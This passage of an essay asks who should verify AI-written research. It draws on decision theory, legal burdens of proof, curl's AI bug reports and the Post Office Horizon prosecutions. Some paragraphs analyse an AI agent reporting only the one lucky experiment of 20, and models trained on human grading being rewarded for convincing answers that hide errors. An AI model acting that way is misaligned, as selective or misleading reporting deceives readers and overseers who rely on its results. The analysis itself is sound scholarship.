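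Kaplow thinks the cost of each kind of error should affect the decision more directly when it concerns future conduct, as with licences. A driving examiner should want more evidence of skill from someone who will carry hazardous chemicals than from someone who will drive a family car. Accepting a lemma is mostly this kind of decision. But machine-written research is a mixed case, like Kaplow's example of drug approval, where the standard of proof also affects which drugs companies develop.

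Suppose a company releases 400 papers, of which 90% are right. Readers who, like the student, need at least an 83% chance that a paper is right decide to trust them. The company notices and releases another 400 that it had held back because only 60% of them are right. If readers can't tell the two batches apart, any given paper now has a 75% chance of being right. That is below the readers' threshold, so trusting the papers was a good policy only until the company reacted to it. OpenAI published nothing on most of the problems it gave its model, so a company in its position may have a large stock of weaker attempts.

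Scepticism, by contrast, can discourage people from publishing correct results. A mathematician working alone might use a model to find a correct proof, realise that nobody will look at it without a formal version, and decide not to publish it. Kaplow calls this kind of loss chilling, and it is easy to overlook because nobody counts the papers that never appeared.

His formula for the expected penalty also suggests why stricter standards might do little to discipline a large producer. If a company posts hundreds of long papers in a day, the chance that anyone will soon notice a particular mistake may be close to zero. A stricter standard for the few papers that somebody reads closely would hardly affect what the company releases. Checking a random sample and publishing the error rate would probably have more effect.

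### Whether the scientist should decide

The student and the engineer each chose their own threshold. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the scientist who announces a result has to choose one too. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

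Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let each user decide what to do, rather than accept or reject it themselves. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict from the laboratory will suit them both. If the laboratory used the strictest standard that anyone might need, it would be too strict for everyone else. The student, for example, would lose 18 days on average instead of 10 if she had to meet the engineer's 99.8%.

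Rudner had expected this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey said that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that Rudner's objection was serious. He also admitted that his view looks nothing like science as we know it. Textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a probability for each.

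Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes two further objections. One is that people treat what scientists say as authoritative and act on it, so scientists share the responsibility for foreseeable harm if they are wrong. The other is that scientists take risks of this kind long before they have a conclusion to report. Douglas discusses studies in which researchers give laboratory animals dioxin, a pollutant, and count the cancers. They have to choose how large a difference between the dosed animals and the others will count as a real effect. A stricter cut-off gives fewer false alarms but misses more real harm. To reduce both errors, they need a better experiment, such as one with more animals. Someone who sees only the final result can't undo these choices.

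Jeffrey seems right that the person who relies on a claim should set the threshold, because the costs of error differ for each user and a producer can't know them all. Mathematicians already have a way of passing uncertainty along. For generations, number theorists published theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and said so at the top. The student could do the same with her lemma, and her readers could apply their own thresholds.

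But this works much better for proofs than for experiments. A properly written proof states its assumptions. An AI agent that runs an experiment may decide which runs to discard, which comparison to report and when to stop, and readers can't tell from the final probability how those decisions affected it. Douglas's objection is strong here. The producer should at least publish those decisions with the probability and say which kind of error it was trying to avoid.

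OpenAI did neither in October. Its warning about the unformalised results would be true of any large set of papers and doesn't help a reader decide about one of them. An estimate of the probability that each paper is correct would have been much more useful, provided somebody later compared the estimates with how many papers turned out to be right. Without that check, a producer could give every paper an estimate of 99%.

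### When nobody knows the probability

The student got her 90% from the model's record, but a new model hardly has one. How long a record a user needs depends on their threshold. If experts check 17 papers drawn at random from the model's output and find no errors, the student can be fairly confident that fewer than one in six are wrong, which is all she needs. (If one in six were wrong, 17 randomly chosen papers would all be correct less than 5% of the time.) The engineer needs to know that fewer than about one in 500 are wrong, so the experts would have to check around 1,500 papers without finding an error. That is about twice the 722 papers that OpenAI released. A good record can therefore justify trust fairly soon for ordinary uses, but it may never be long enough for high-stakes uses, and somebody will have to check the particular claim.

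A strong record can also outweigh signs that a particular paper is wrong. Koppl points out the same problem for juries. If jurors are already 80% sure that a defendant is guilty because of his criminal record, and need only 70% to convict, they should convict even when the rest of the evidence points somewhat towards innocence. Similarly, suppose 95% of a model's papers are right, and the student finds one that makes little sense on a quick read. Even if false papers are three times as likely as true ones to read like that, the chance that this one is right is still about 86%, which is above her threshold for using it. Even so, she would be wise to spend an hour looking for the problem first.

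Some statisticians would avoid probabilities when there is no good basis for them. Jeffrey discusses Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The student could lose at most 100 days by using the lemma and 20 by leaving it out, so under this rule she should leave it out, or check it if that takes less than 20 days. Jeffrey objects that this amounts to assuming that nature is her opponent. The rule would also forbid her to trust any model, however good its record, as long as a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection. He grants that extreme caution is sometimes sensible, but says that we lack an account of when. It plausibly makes sense when the worst outcome is ruinous and irreversible, as might happen if a company released a dangerous model because of a false safety finding.

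### When other people bear the cost

The formula assumes that one person bears both costs. Suppose the student would lose only 10 of the 100 days, because her co-authors would do most of the repairs, but would spend all 20 days on the longer route herself. Her threshold falls from 83% to 33%. She would then use lemmas that are probably false, even though her co-authors would lose far more time on repairs than she would.

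Later work widens the gap. If five other people build on her thesis and each would also lose 100 days to a false lemma, the total loss is 600 days. If the lemma is 90% likely to be true, using it now loses 60 days on average, compared with 18 for leaving it out, but she may still use it because she counts only her own average loss of 10. Leaving out a true lemma can delay later work too, but people usually notice when they lack a result they need and can go back for it, whereas they may build on a false one for years. The loss from accepting a false claim therefore tends to grow the longer the error goes unnoticed, and nobody can know the total when they first rely on the claim.

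A check is also more valuable when it helps several readers. Suppose ten students in different departments each want to use the lemma, with the same potential losses as the first. A check is worth at most 10 days to any one of them, so if it takes 60 days, none of them will do it, even though together they stand to lose 100 days without it.

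## Who can check a claim most cheaply

If OpenAI had checked the lemma before release, one check would have served all ten students. The main economic argument for putting the verification burden on the producer generalises from cases like this:

- AI has made it cheap to generate a claim that looks plausible.
- Checking the claim has not become equally cheap.
- Every reader who wants to be sure has to pay for a check.
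- The producer should therefore check the claim once, before releasing it.

If ten people would otherwise repeat the same check, one party should do it and share the result. That party could be a journal, a foundation or the first student who needs the lemma. It has to be the producer only if the producer can do the check with less effort than the others, or has something needed for it that they lack.

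### How the cost of writing kept weak papers out

Even a weak paper used to take months to write. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that this effort worked as a rough filter. A referee could assume that an author who had spent a year on a manuscript was serious about it. Now an author can produce a manuscript within a day, so referees receive more papers and can infer less about each one from the fact that someone wrote it.

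Ma points out that a field can keep up only while the time it takes to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, is no more than the time its members have.

An expert can often guess from an abstract whether a result is new and important. To find out whether it is true, she has to work out exactly what the paper claims, which evidence supports each claim, and what unstated assumptions the author made. Ma thinks the usual form of a paper makes this harder than necessary, because the author turns linked claims and evidence into a story that each reader has to take apart again.

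### Blueprints

Ma proposes that the author write the web down once and publish it alongside the paper as a "blueprint". This is a diagram in which each box holds a claim, a piece of evidence, an assumption or something similar, and arrows show which boxes support or contradict others.

Suppose an AI agent reports that a new fertiliser raises wheat yields by 8%. In a blueprint, that claim might rest on a trial in 40 plots and on the assumption that all the plots had similar soil. A statistician could check the trial while a soil scientist checked the assumption, and neither would have to read the whole paper. A reviewer who doubts the assumption can attach an objection to the claim, and the author must then answer it or mark the claim as less secure. Ma's prototype also warns the author if a claim is marked as supported but has no support attached.

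The idea comes from mathematicians who use Lean. They split a long proof into a diagram of small lemmas so that many people, including non-experts, can each formalise one. Lean can check whether a lemma is finished, but nothing comparable exists for a claim about soil.

Ma acknowledges the weaknesses of blueprints. An AI model can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper, and an author can hide the hard step inside one large box. Journals might demand blueprints without saving referees any work. Nobody has yet fully tested whether blueprints make checking faster. They are most likely to help by committing the producer to particular steps, which makes it easier for a critic to identify the one that fails.

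### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used the term "cheapest cost avoider" for whoever could prevent an accident at the lowest cost. A bottling company, for example, can test bottles for cracks much more cheaply than its customers can. If the company has to pay for injuries, it will test whenever testing costs less than the injuries it would prevent.

Under the usual negligence test, a court decides whether a precaution would have been worth its cost. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, propose that the court decide only which party was in the best position to make that calculation and act on it. It isn't obvious which party that is for machine-written research. OpenAI may be better at finding errors in papers its systems write, but readers know better how much an error would harm them.

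*The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises an objection by the economist Mario Rizzo, who thinks courts lack the information to identify the cheaper cost avoider when technology keeps changing. This is a serious problem for research. A proof that takes a specialist a month to check this year might take a program an hour next year, so any rule that names who can check a claim most easily could soon be out of date.

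Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, apply similar reasoning to evidence. By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production. In their model, both sides already know what the evidence shows and only have to decide whether to pay to present it. If a patient has to show that her surgeon was careless, she will pay only if he was. The surgeon will present nothing, because he wins anyway if she has no evidence. If he has to show that he was careful, he will pay only if he was, and she will present nothing. To keep the total cost down, the court should put the burden on the patient when

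(chance he was careless) × (her cost of showing it) < (chance he was careful) × (his cost of showing it).

Suppose each of OpenAI's papers has a 90% chance of being right. The formula then puts the burden on OpenAI only if a reader would need more than nine times as much effort to show that a paper is wrong as OpenAI would need to show that one is right. This is because OpenAI would have to defend nine sound papers for every wrong one that a reader would have to challenge.

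That argument for default trust assumes both sides already know which papers are wrong. Readers don't know which paper in ten is wrong, so they would have to check all ten, and so would OpenAI. The 90% figure therefore matters much less than who can check a paper with less effort and how many readers would otherwise repeat the work.

Hay and Spier were trying to make trials cheaper. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, instead asks how trials affect what people do beforehand, and reaches a different result. If the dispute is over whether the surgeon was careful, putting the burden of proof on the patient gives surgeons the strongest incentive to be careful. This result would matter if a student sought compensation from OpenAI for carelessness, but it matters less to the question of whether she may use a lemma, because that depends on whether the lemma is true.

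### What only the producer has

A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, so OpenAI's private records add little. If the model failed 30 times before it found a proof, a reader may want to be more careful, but she can still check every step of the 31st attempt.

Experimental results can be hard to check from the paper alone. Suppose an AI agent tries 20 ways of training a model to be more honest, none of which works, and each test has a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck. The chance that at least one test shows an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent writes up only that test, the paper will look convincing. Anyone with the log of all 20 tests could see the problem in minutes. Without the log, a reader would probably have to repeat the experiment.

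The producer is also the only party that can supply the prompts, which show whether somebody asked the agent to test an idea or to find support for it, and the computing records, which show whether the agent ran more experiments than it reported. If the model is private, only the producer can give it the same task again to see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

Hay and Spier describe a defendant who could easily present perfectly reliable evidence of what he did, such as a videotape, but doesn't. The court can infer that the tape would hurt his case, whatever the standard of proof. Readers could draw a similar inference when a producer withholds its logs, but more cautiously, because a company may also want to keep its methods secret. Even a producer that releases everything should also provide a short account of what it tried, because it knows which of its files matter. Hay and Spier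 point out that a party who has to search through the other side's files may spend a great deal and find nothing.

### Security reports at curl

Maintainers of open-source software have dealt with easily produced AI-written claims for longer than mathematicians have. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Between 2019 and July 2025, the project paid more than $90,000 for reports of 81 genuine security holes, according to its lead developer in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). But about 20% of the 2025 reports were AI "slop", and only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities.

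curl had seven people to deal with them. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, writes that assessing a report takes anything from hours to several days and usually involves several of the seven. The reporter risked almost nothing. The average reward was about $1,100, so even a report with a 1% chance of being right was worth about $11 to its sender, who could probably have generated it for less.

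Stenberg tried to make reporters more careful. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that he added a form asking whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little. On 1 February 2026, curl ended the rewards.

The false reports soon disappeared, but maintainers still had many reports to check. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported in April that 15–16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, many others described ordinary bugs, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. In one week in October, curl received about ten reports a day.

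Ending the rewards may have helped, but the AI tools improved over the same months, so the figures don't isolate the effect of either. They do show that better claims can create more work for checkers, because a maintainer can quickly dismiss an obviously invented report but has to investigate a plausible one. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The company has an interest in making raw AI scans look expensive, but curl's maintainers often need far longer than half an hour.

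Default scepticism wouldn't solve curl's problem. People keep telling Stenberg to ignore the reports, but Stenberg (2026) answers in *ignore the slop* that this would leave curl's users exposed to real security holes. In terms of the threshold formula, a false rejection would do too much harm.

### More ideas than scientists can test

Scientists have a milder version of the same problem. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Google, MIT and elsewhere surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

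Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Codreanu told Gamble that the size of this "verification tax" surprised him (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). But on these figures, most of them still come out well ahead, because they spent a quarter or less. For someone who saves seven hours, that is at most an hour and three-quarters of checking.

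The survey is weaker evidence for the argument about the effort of checking than it first seems. The scientists were mostly checking work they had asked an AI system to do, so they were producers as well as checkers and could stop whenever checking took too long. Nobody is as free to skip checking OpenAI's papers if a rival might use them. Hall adds that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not measure how good the untested hypotheses were, and a long list of poor hypotheses does little harm if nobody acts on them.

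### Claims that are easy to check

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check the multiplication by hand in well under an hour. Claims like this take so little work to check that it hardly matters who does it.

Producers can sometimes make a claim much easier to check. A Lean proof does this for a theorem, though someone must still check that the Lean statement matches the paper. A security researcher can do it with a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. Stenberg says that writing one used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". Producers who can make a claim this much easier to check with so little effort should nearly always have to do so.

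A reproducer shows that a software fault exists, but a maintainer still has to decide whether an attacker could use it. In biology, there may be no shortcut. If a model predicts what a new protein does, Hall notes, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. The producer may not be able to do this more cheaply than anyone else, and the cheapest checker may be a university with the right laboratory.

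### If AI does the checking

If an AI model could reliably check the student's lemma for $20, ten students would spend $200 between them, and there would be little reason to argue over who should pay. Apart from the question of how reliable such checkers are, Ma gives two reasons not to count on them. First, paper mills and careless authors will keep using worse systems as long as they benefit from papers that merely look right. Second, better AI lets one person produce many more papers, while somebody still has to check each one separately.

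Ma's point about careless authors is convincing. The point about separate checks is less convincing, because a company also has to generate each paper separately, and 722 AI agents could read 722 papers at once. If checking a paper cost less than writing it, checkers could keep up with any number of papers. Some of Ma's evidence that AI checkers are weak also dates from 2024 and 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

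AI also makes it easier to raise objections. For more than fifty years, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has invited readers to report errors in his books, and he insists on verifying each report himself. In *Moratorium* (2026), Knuth says that readers with AI now send reports faster than he can read them. He will not look at any report sent after 25 November until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book in question. In a random sample, he found that the vast majority of recent reports repeated earlier ones.

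If the burden should fall on whoever can check a claim with the least effort, Knuth is well placed to bear it, since he knows his books better than anyone and takes responsibility for every mistake. Even so, he has run out of time. If producers had to answer every objection, readers could swamp them, just as reporters swamped curl. Knuth's planned list of known errors should help, because readers could see what others had already found. Since 26 October, curl has similarly made reports of less serious vulnerabilities public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that each report still takes as much work, but hopes that more people will share the work.

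### Producers checking their own work

The producer of a claim may be able to check it most easily, but readers can't necessarily rely on that check. In Hay and Spier's model, the side with the burden of proof presents its evidence only if the evidence helps its case. A company could likewise check a paper five times and publish only the one check that the paper passed. If the company uses the same model to write and check the paper, the model may also repeat its mistakes when checking.

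A case from November suggests that a producer's judgement can be off even when its work is good. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, sent curl an automated email with 45 of them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, explains that curl had asked to take part and that each finding came with a reproducer and in many cases a suggested fix. curl's maintainers went through all 45:

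| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Anthropic had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, about 91%, but maintainers agreed that the problem was a vulnerability in only 11%. curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the second figure. The fix proposed in the completely wrong finding would have replaced correct code with code that had the vulnerability the finding described.

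People outside AI companies exaggerate too. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. This suggests that the producer should supply whatever makes a claim easier to check, such as a formal proof, a reproducer or a full log, and pay for the check if it can, but that somebody else should decide whether the claim passes. This division matters less with Lean, because any reader can rerun the program and get the same answer.

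### Wasted checks and researchers without money

If the producer has to check every claim before release, it will check many that nobody ever uses. At 60 days each, checking OpenAI's 419 unformalised papers would take one specialist more than 100 years. If readers only ever wanted to build on 40 of them, checking those would take about ten. For proofs, it may therefore be cheaper to make the producer pay for a check only when a reader first needs the result, and to make the outcome public. That wouldn't work for records of experiments, which the producer has to keep from the start.

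Cost also affects who can publish. If an independent check costs $5,000, OpenAI could pay for checks of all 419 papers with about $2.1 million, but a mathematician at a small university who used a chatbot to prove one lemma might not be able to afford a single check. A strict duty to check would then leave more of the field to the companies whose output created the problem. Codreanu and colleagues mention a related worry that computing costs will widen the gap between rich laboratories and poorer institutions.

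A company with hundreds of papers can take up a whole field's time, while a mathematician with one lemma adds very little to anyone's reading. It would be reasonable to exempt people who release only a few papers and can't afford checks, and to have a journal or a public fund pay for the checks instead. But a large producer could exploit this exemption by releasing its papers under many names, just as bug reporters whom curl had banned could return the next day with new accounts.

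## The case for trusting machine findings by default

If machine-written results could stand until somebody objected to them, the mathematician with one lemma and no money would not need an exemption. She could post the lemma, and the doctoral student could use it the same day. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether we may trust one another's word by default.

### Taking someone's word for it

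A visitor asks a stranger the way to the station and walks off in the direction he points. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), would say that only experience can justify her trust in him. We believe witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts, and if we found otherwise, we would stop. On this view, testimony is evidence like any other, and anyone who relies on it needs grounds.

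The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they are told. He pointed to small children, who believe everything and become warier as they discover that people lie. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, they would start out suspicious.

C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) raises another difficulty for Hume. To learn that reports usually match the facts, you would have to check a great many reports against what you had seen yourself, and hardly anyone has done that. Most people, for example, know their own date of birth only because somebody told them. The experience Hume appeals to already consists largely of other people's testimony.

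In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker assesses testimony speaker by speaker instead of trying to justify it as a whole. She argues that a listener needs grounds for thinking that the speaker is sincere and knows about the subject, though these grounds can be slight. For example, a visitor can notice that a stranger sounds local and isn't smirking. But Fricker denies that we have a "presumptive right" to believe whatever we are told, a presumption much like the legal kind.

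The student may use the lemma the model wrote for her until her examiner finds something wrong with it, if Reid and Coady are right about machines as well as people. But if Hume and Fricker are right, the examiner can reasonably ask what she knows about the model.

### Burge's argument

Tyler Burge gave the most careful defence of the presumption in *Content Preservation* (1993). Suppose a colleague tells the student that the lemma holds for every prime above 3. Burge's argument then runs as follows:

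1. The student understands the sentence. She may rely on her understanding without first proving that it works, just as she relies on her memory.
2. It takes an ability to reason to produce a sentence that makes sense and present it as true. Such a sentence therefore normally comes from a rational source.
3. One of the main functions of reason is to find and present truths. Other things being equal, a rational source is a source of truths.
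4. The student may therefore accept the sentence unless she has stronger reasons not to.

This gives her only a starting point. Burge doesn't say how likely the sentence is to be true, so the engineer who needs to be 99.8% sure gets very little from it. Liars are also an obvious problem, because they may reason extremely well. Burge replies that a lie serves some special interest of the liar, and that a listener who sees no sign of such an interest can ignore the possibility of a lie. Fricker's supporters could answer that speakers often have such an interest, as the colleague would if he wanted a job.

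The argument applies only when the reader understands the claim, which is already a problem for some of the October papers. A reader who can't follow a manuscript is not yet entitled to believe it.

Burge's argument also assumes that intelligible sentences come from rational sources. That was a safe assumption in 1993, when people produced almost all of them. Since then, chatbots have written fluent paragraphs about theorems that don't exist, so fluency is weaker evidence of reasoning than it used to be. But a model that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture is surely reasoning in whatever sense matters here. Burge considered machines in a 1998 paper on the four-colour theorem, whose proof depends on a computer's check of more than a thousand cases. He thought that a mathematician could rely on the computer in much the way she relies on a colleague.

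When the source is a language model, the weakest part of Burge's argument is its claim about the function of reason. A model's abilities depend on what its developers rewarded in training. If the proof checker Lean grades every attempt, the model gets rewarded for correct proofs, and Burge's claim is at least as plausible for the model as for a mathematician. If a person or another model grades each answer by reading it, the model gets rewarded for convincing the reader. Many convincing answers will be true, but an answer with an error the reader can't see gets the same reward. So Burge's argument gives more support to trusting machine-written proofs than to trusting machine-written reports of experiments.

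### A source with nothing to lose

Fricker requires a speaker we trust to be both competent and sincere. The competence requirement is fairly easy to apply to machines because we can test it. Sincerity is harder to apply. A model has less reason to lie about a lemma than a researcher who wants a job, but sincerity also includes saying when one is only half sure. Fear of embarrassment helps make human colleagues do this, and a model has no such fear.

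*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) looks for a substitute for sincerity. It starts from competence and attention to the needs of the people who depend on the testimony, both of which philosophers commonly expect of a trustworthy witness. From these it works out the conditions a model's output must meet for professionals to rely on it, without assuming that the model believes or intends anything. One condition is "epistemic humility". In a research paper, this would presumably mean marking the steps most likely to fail, which a model could do whether or not it has beliefs.

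Reputation is harder to replace, because a company's reputation works differently from an author's. A mathematician who publishes a false proof can expect readers to be more skeptical of her next paper. OpenAI withdrew three of 722 papers, and its standing is unlikely to depend on any one of the rest. Its reputation gives it a reason to keep its overall error rate low, but little reason to worry about the particular manuscript in which the student found her lemma.

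### Informants and instruments

People can rely on a machine's output without thinking the machine is sincere, as they do with a thermometer. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) borrows a distinction from Miranda Fricker and Edward Craig between informants, whose word we take, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers. It criticizes people for treating AI systems as informants about facts and reasoning while dismissing whatever the same systems write about their own inner states. The strongest objection to its argument, according to the paper, is that the two kinds of report may really be different.

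A producer could be similarly selective by asking readers to believe a model's paper as they would a colleague's, and then explaining after an error that all software has bugs.

If a research model is an instrument, Burge's argument doesn't apply. We trust thermometers because somebody calibrated them. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) explain how similar trust can be justified for computer simulations that are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. They argue that a scientist may believe the result if the simulation is a reliable process, which she can check by testing the program against known answers, comparing it with other models, looking at its past successes and asking experts.

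This is Hume's position applied to machines, but it is harder to apply to a research model than to a thermometer. A manufacturer can test a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, and its later readings will be much like those tests. A research model gets a new problem every time, so its success with 300 theorems in one area may be only weak evidence that it will get a lemma right in another, and even weaker evidence that it will get an experiment right.

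### What scientists already rely on

The practical case for default trust is stronger than the philosophical one. If 90% of OpenAI's 419 unformalised papers are correct, a ban on using them would exclude about 377 correct papers along with about 42 incorrect ones. The more accurate the model, the more correct papers a ban would exclude for each incorrect one.

Scientists also rely every day on tools and results they have never checked. A biologist fits a curve with a statistics package without reading its code. Number theorists cite one another's preprints before peer review. It would be strange to accept an unrefereed lemma from a stranger but refuse the same lemma, with the same proof, because a machine wrote it.

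That is a good argument against treating machine-written proofs worse than comparable human ones. The comparison with software is less helpful, because people trust a popular package after it has been widely used, and nobody has used a lemma that appeared last week. If the package computed averages wrongly, one of its thousands of users would probably notice.

A closer comparison is with software that a laboratory writes for its own use. In 2006 Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist in California, retracted five papers on the shapes of proteins because a program his laboratory used had swapped two columns of data, which reversed a sign and turned the structures inside out. The earliest paper was five years old by then. Other biologists had built on the structures, and some whose results disagreed with them had struggled to convince reviewers. The error was discovered when a Swiss group published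 a related structure that didn't match. The mistake was eventually corrected under default trust, but until then the burden of proof fell on the researchers who were right.

### Section 69 and its repeal

English criminal courts now trust computers by default. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, and that it had either been working properly or had no fault that affected the record. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, summarised these conditions in a House of Lords debate in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

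The conditions weren't hard to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the prosecution relied on till rolls, and the only person who vouched for the tills was a store detective. The House of Lords held that this was enough.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, wanted section 69 repealed. In a 1997 report, it argued that people who receive a computer record often can't know whether the computer was working. It also thought that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by incorrectly entered data. As Computer Weekly reports, it recommended that courts presume a computer has worked correctly unless there is explicit evidence that it hasn't. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999.

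The presumption that replaced it is mild in principle. Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that a defendant needs only a little evidence to rebut it. Whoever relies on the record must then prove that it is reliable, and a prosecutor must do so to the criminal standard. This is much like the presumption that seemed most suitable for OpenAI's manuscripts, which protects each paper until somebody makes a specific objection, so the way the legal presumption worked in practice is a useful test.

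### The Horizon prosecutions

From 1999 the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to repay any shortfall for which they were responsible. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted the sub-postmaster for theft or false accounting. Faults in Horizon led to more than 900 wrongful prosecutions, according to Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight*.

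Seema Misra ran a branch in Surrey where Horizon showed a shortfall of about £74,000. She denied taking the money but couldn't explain where it had gone. A jury convicted her in 2010, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

To rebut the presumption, Misra needed evidence of a fault in Horizon, but from her branch she could see little more than the figures on her screen. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and detailed transaction records. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for both, but Misra, as a sub-postmaster, had to ask the Post Office, which was prosecuting her.

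No single defendant could have paid to obtain the evidence and have it checked. About 550 sub-postmasters finally did so by suing the Post Office together, with money from a company that finances lawsuits. Their experts examined the error records, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but the claimants' legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million on its defence.

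Lawyers disagree about how far the presumption was to blame. The Post Office had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and the Court of Appeal found in 2021 that it had failed in that duty so badly that many of the prosecutions were an abuse of the court's process. If the Post Office had handed over the error log, the defence could easily have met Mason's low threshold. Section 69 might not have protected the defendants, since a Fujitsu engineer could have vouched for Horizon just as the store detective vouched for the tills.

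Still, the presumption made it easier for the Post Office not to check whether Horizon worked. A prosecutor who had to prove that it did would have had to ask Fujitsu about the system, and might have learned of problems. Under the presumption, knowing less about Horizon made the Post Office's case stronger. The Court of Appeal said that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss and leaving the sub-postmaster to show otherwise. Probable Futures, a research project on the use of AI in policing and the courts, concludes that a system's developers and the prosecution should bear the burden of proving it reliable.

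Horizon's errors were also harder to recognize than the kind the Law Commission had expected, because a false shortfall of a few thousand pounds looks exactly like a theft.

### Attempts to reform the presumption

In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the presumption as more than two decades old and accepts that the law has to adapt as the world changes. The justice minister Sarah Sackman warned against accepting digital evidence with "no questions asked".

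Ministers also had reasons for caution. Nearly every criminal case now involves a computer, and trials would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that each one worked. The Ministry of Justice mentioned rape cases, which often depend on digital evidence. It suggested that the law might distinguish evidence that a computer only stores or passes on, such as text messages, from evidence that software generates. Horizon's shortfalls clearly belong to the second group. So does a theorem that a model has proved, unlike a human proof typed up on a laptop.

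Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 in February 2026 but withdrew the proposal. Her replacement in March, printed by Parallel Parliament, would have abolished the presumption. Courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have dealt with the worry about delay, because courts would have admitted most text messages unchallenged. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, added that France, Germany and India are all stricter about computer evidence than England, and that their criminal courts still function.

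Baroness Kidron asked how the victim of a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced it. The government preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew this proposal too. The bill became law on 8 May as the *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (UK Parliament).

A week earlier, the committee that writes the procedure rules had approved a draft to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked correctly. The draft is narrower than what the peers had asked for. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft's purpose as encouraging compliance with conditions already in the statute. One of them, in section 129 of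 the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires proof that the information people fed into a machine was accurate. That wouldn't have helped Misra much, because the fault was in the software.

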